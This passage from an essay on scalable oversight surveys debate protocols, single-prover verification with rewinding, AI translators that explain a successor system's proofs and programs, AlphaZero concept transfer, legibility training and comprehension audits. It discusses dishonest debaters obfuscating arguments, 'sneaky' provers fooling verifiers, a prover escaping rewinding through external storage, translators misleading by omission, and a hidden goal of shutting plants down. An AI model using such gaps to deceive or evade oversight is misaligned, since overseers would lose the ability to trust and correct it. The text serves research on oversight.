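Another option is to use human judgment sparingly. In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent a task as a computation in which most steps are mechanical and some are questions for a person. They model the person as an oracle, which means the protocol uses the person's answers without any description of how the person reaches them. Classical interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier checks the claims of a single powerful prover, don't work in general for such computations because they require a precise mathematical description of every step.

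The simplest version has three stages:

1. One AI system, A, writes out every step of the computation, including the answers it predicts people would give.
2. Its opponent, B, points to a step that it considers wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step, asking a person if the step requires judgment.

If A's record is correct, no objection from B will succeed. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest B can point to it. The number of human answers stays the same however long the computation is.

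People don't always give the same answer, so another version uses probabilities. In the caffeine review, A might leave out a study and predict that three quarters of people would call the study clearly flawed. If B objects, the verifier puts the question to many people, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The final result must not be too sensitive to small errors in these probabilities. If it magnifies them by at most a factor of K, the number of human answers needed grows with K² but not with the length of the review. Still, with the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 would require about 20 million answers to the disputed question. Those constants were presumably chosen to prove the theorem rather than to guide practice.

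Doubly-efficient debate also requires A to write out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to documenting how and why every piece of a large program works. Debaters could save effort by expanding only the part in dispute, but a dishonest debater could then break an easy question into subquestions so hard that neither side can find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this by having the opponent assign a probability to each subclaim, but their solution works only for arguments that don't depend on small changes in those probabilities.

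Li and colleagues include a related rule under which a debater loses if their argument is too sensitive to single errors. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. Her opponent, Bob, has about a one in four chance of finding one of these by picking at random. If Alice instead says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and Bob can object to her argument on that ground.

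Each paper Bob picks can become the subject of another such argument. With three levels, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false claim, so about 190 runs would find one 95% of the time. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ claims, almost a million. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment purely as an oracle.

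### Doing without a truthful opponent

All these debates assume that an honest and capable opponent is available. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) drop that assumption and use a single untrusted prover. This can't work for every computation, because if the result depends on every one of a million human judgments, the verifier has to check them all. They therefore focus on robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change.

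Suppose a review depends on 1,000 judgments, and its conclusion would hold even if any 50 of them changed. The prover supplies all 1,000 answers and a proof that the conclusion follows from them. The proof covers the mechanical steps, so people only need to check a sample of the judgments. If the conclusion is false, more than 50 of the answers must be wrong, and a verifier who asks people 60 of the questions, chosen at random, has a more than 95% chance of finding a wrong answer.

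The prover must not be able to adapt its answers to earlier questions. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, prevent this by saving the prover's state, asking one question, restoring the saved state and asking the next. The prover can't remember the earlier questions, so it can't coordinate its answers. This makes checking more efficient than in the protocols of Chen and colleagues and requires no cryptography. The method fails if the prover can save information in external storage that the verifier doesn't also restore.

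Many safety questions are not robust. If a plan is acceptable only when each of its 1,000 steps is acceptable, one wrong judgment changes the result, and checking 60 steps at random has only a 6% chance of finding it. An opponent who knew which step was bad could point it out, but the overseer would then again depend on the opponent being honest.

People also make mistakes when they check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* calculates how these mistakes limit a review in which a single failed check leads to rejection. Each additional check makes a false claim less likely to pass but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If people wrongly fail 2% of correct answers, a true claim passes five checks about 90% of the time but 60 checks only about 30% of the time. Breaking the review into easier checks can help if it reduces the error rate enough.

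That analysis covers only statements that are definitely true or false, which may exclude much of what people recognize on sight. The protocols with an oracle can include such judgments, but they define the correct answer as the one humans give, so they will reproduce any prejudice that most people share.

### Asking without words

Brown-Cohen and colleagues stated in 2023 that their debaters must be able to produce long arguments in natural language. But the mathematics only requires that a question to the oracle be a string of bits, which could encode a picture, and that the answer be yes or no.

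Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with questions of this kind. As in the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, a classifier replaced the human judge and was given only six pixels of each image. The verifier typically needed about 76 of the classifier's answers, even for a computation that used 67 million, and had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. The verifier saved time only for computations with more than about seven million questions, but an overseer with human judges would care more about how many answers the verifier needed.

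A successor system without language could therefore take part in such a protocol if somebody put the marked questions in a form people can answer. A person could watch a simulated video of a robot carrying a patient and say whether the robot was handling her safely. To judge harm, the person could compare two simulations, one in which the robot acts and one in which it does nothing. People would write the question once, in words, and the system would supply only the cases. The system would also have to predict people's answers. A language model can partly learn to do this from human writing, but a successor might have to learn it from labeled examples.

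Whatever turns the system's internal numbers into a video then becomes part of the trusted base. If the planner's encoder has discarded information about the patient's hand, the video can't show the robot crushing it. The two simulations also have to agree about hidden facts such as an allergy, which trials often can't reveal. Some judgments also depend on things that no picture shows, such as whether a patient asked for the fatal injection a doctor is giving.

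## Recovering explanations from formal artifacts

If a successor system can't explain its proofs and programs, a second AI system that can use language might explain them instead. This translator would describe each artifact in prose and answer the overseer's questions. It could draw on the artifact, the successor's behavior on other problems, and the weights and activations of the successor's network.

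Suppose a successor system writes a program that decides which emergency call gets the next free ambulance, along with a proof that no ambulance stands idle while a call is waiting. A translator could learn from the code that the program puts the most urgent calls first. It could also ask the successor to write a program for a city with twice as many ambulances and see whether the rule changes. To find out why the successor prefers this rule, the translator might have to look inside the successor's neural network.

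### Summarizing a proof or a program

Programs are usually easier to explain than proofs because the translator can run them. If the overseer asks what happens when two equally urgent calls arrive together, the translator can run the program on that case and report the result.

Some proofs may have no useful summary. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, point out that mathematicians can usually summarize even a very long human proof by its main lemmas and ideas, whereas machine-generated proofs often have little visible structure. For example, in 2016 a solver produced a certificate of about 200 terabytes showing that any division of the positive whole numbers into two groups puts three numbers with a² + b² = c² in the same group. A translator could accurately report that the solver had ruled out every case, but this wouldn't explain why the result is true.

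Yu and Jia propose giving each reader a "projection", a shortened version that fits the time the reader has and loses no more than a set amount of meaning. A person might see the top levels of an argument, with short codes standing in for the parts left out. Yu and Jia concede that there is no agreed measure of lost meaning, and that some proofs may have no projection that is both faithful enough and possible for people to follow. Length alone doesn't make a proof impossible to explain, though, since people could describe the main ideas of the Riemann proof.

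### Comparing similar cases

A translator can also learn from how the successor's choices change with the problem. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev et al., 2025) describes a chess position in which a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then withdrew it to the grandmaster's square.

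The detour makes sense only because AlphaZero planned to follow it by giving up its queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better if Black's pawn has advanced and losing if it hasn't. Comparing the two positions is enough to explain the detour.

Choosing which cases to compare is difficult. If 20 yes-or-no details describe an emergency call, there are about a million possible calls. The translator could start with one call and change only one detail for each comparison, which takes only 20 comparisons. But it could then miss a rule that applies only when two particular details occur together.

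### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

A system that has learned nothing from people may still have some of their concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the numbers inside AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked in AlphaZero for concepts that human players didn't have.

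Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of numbers that gives each chess position a score. Multiplying each number in the list by the matching number inside the network and adding the results gives the score. Suppose the network contains only three numbers, which are (2, 5, 1) after a move AlphaZero chose and (2, 3, 4) after one it rejected. The concept (0, 1, 0) gives these positions scores of 5 and 3, so it could be part of the reason for the choice. Schut and colleagues searched for lists, mostly zeros, that scored AlphaZero's preferred line of play at least as high as the rejected lines at every step.

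Next, they tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating it. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They also removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because they weren't clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, which left about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to these puzzles, without any description of the concepts, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

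| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% correct to 47%. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample was small. They note that the first puzzles may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped to separate this effect from learning the concepts, but the study did not include one.

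The experiment is still encouraging because it suggests that people can learn from a system that has no language. However, the grandmasters were among the best players in the world at a game whose rules they shared with AlphaZero. An overseer evaluating a new kind of plan might have no comparable experts to rely on.

The method also doesn't produce explanations in words. Schut and colleagues wrote their own descriptions of some concepts and warn that these may be incomplete. They add that describing a new concept in existing words will make it sound like existing concepts. A translator describing new concepts in words would have the same problem.

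### Training solutions to be easy to check

A system that can use natural language can also produce answers people can't follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

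Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller verifier. In each round, the verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct. The prover then earned rewards in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The next verifier trained on solutions from both roles.

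Over several rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool and people became better at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as the model's solutions had been before training, and more of them were correct. But the prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". People also became worse at spotting errors in sneaky solutions, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

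One suggestion in the paper is to let one model solve the problem freely and train another to turn its work into a readable solution. Kim and Lee (2026) develop this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They leave the solver unchanged and train a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a less capable system can check, while keeping the solver's answer.

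This arrangement would suit a successor system, which wouldn't have to learn to write. But requiring the translator to keep the answer is a weak requirement when a checker has already confirmed that answer. An overseer who wants to know how a proof works needs the translator to describe that proof, not a more familiar argument for the same theorem.

### When the explanation is wrong

Suppose the ambulance program serves the most urgent calls first but favors one district when two calls are equally urgent. The translator tells the overseer that the program breaks such ties in favor of whoever has waited longer. The proof that no ambulance stands idle is still valid, because it doesn't cover the order of calls. The checker therefore can't detect the false description, whether the translator gave it by accident or on purpose.

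One remedy is to turn the explanation into formal claims. The overseer could ask for a proof that, of two equally urgent calls, the program always serves the one that has waited longer. A prover could instead find a counterexample, such as a call from the favored district that is served after one minute, ahead of an equally urgent call that has waited for five. Somebody would have to check that the formal claim matched the explanation, since a language model may fix errors in a false argument while translating it into Lean. An explanation of a proof needs a further check, because a lemma it cites can be true but unused in the original proof.

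Formal claims don't help with omissions. If the translator says only that urgent calls come first, everything it says is true and provable.

Using several translators makes omissions less likely. If three translators each have a 20% chance of omitting the preferred district, independently of one another, the chance that all three omit it is 0.8%. But if half of each translator's omissions come from a blind spot they all share, the chance is at least 10%. Translators built from similar language models could easily share blind spots. When their explanations differ about what the program does in a particular case, the overseer can run the program on that case to see which explanation is right.

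She can also test whether the explanation lets people predict what the program will do, much as the last stage of the chess experiment tested the grandmasters. Suppose one decision in ten is between equally urgent calls. A reader who knows only that urgent calls come first will get the other nine right and guess correctly about half the time on the tenth, for a score of about 95%. Because a high score can hide an omission, the overseer should also examine the mistakes. If they all involve equally urgent calls, the explanation has left out how the program chooses between them.

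Predictions are the most useful of these checks for programs, because they test the reader's understanding against what the program does. They can catch errors and omissions without anyone judging the prose, as long as the test includes the right cases. For a proof, the overseer could ask readers whether the theorem would still hold without one of its assumptions, and a prover could sometimes determine the answer.

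### Comprehension audits

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield proposed a formal way to test whether people understand machine-made work. They are concerned about AI companies, where AI systems now write most of the code. In public AI projects on GitHub, they found that the number of comments human reviewers wrote per line of code had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Comments are only a rough measure of attention, so Bodkin and colleagues want to test understanding directly.

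An independent auditor would choose a piece of research or software and question the people responsible for it, as in a thesis defense. Those people would have to explain how it works, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI tools to find and display their work but not to generate answers. Short notice would make it hard to study for the audit. The auditor would look for evidence that they had understood the work when they approved it. If they failed, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem.

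Auditors could check a random sample of the work. If people don't understand a quarter of the items, a sample of 17 has a 99% chance of including at least one of those. The sample would have to be 90 items for the same chance if people don't understand 5% of them.

Nobody has tried these audits yet, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules need refinement. They also discuss the risk that auditors who depend on a company for work or access will hesitate to fail it.

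Bodkin and colleagues let auditors use AI to learn about the work beforehand. If an auditor and an overseer of a successor system both learned about the ambulance program from the same translator, they might agree on a false account of it. The auditor should therefore compare the overseer's answers with what the program does.

### What a translator could restore

A translator could restore much of the argument and answer many follow-up questions about the artifact. It could run a program on a new case, rerun a prover with a changed assumption, or explain one step of a proof in more detail. It could also help the overseer put a question into formal language, although somebody would still have to check that the formal version matches what she meant.

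The translator could also volunteer some information. In the vacation example, the successor might have no concept of a passport, but a translator that had learned from human writing could see that the plan included a flight to Bali and ask whether the traveler had one. It couldn't pass on a danger that only the successor had noticed unless the artifact or the successor's behavior or network contained some sign of it.

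Questions about the successor's reasons are harder to answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish a legible solution, which people can check, from an explanation of how the model reached it, and note that either can exist without the other. In the chemical plant example, the two systems returned identical programs and proofs, although one had the goal of shutting plants down. A translator that saw only the programs and proofs would have no basis for explaining the two systems' outputs differently.

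Its best chance of telling the two systems apart would be to study both their behavior and their networks. The chess experiment is only a first step toward this, because the grandmasters already knew that AlphaZero was trying to win and just had to learn how its moves served that goal.
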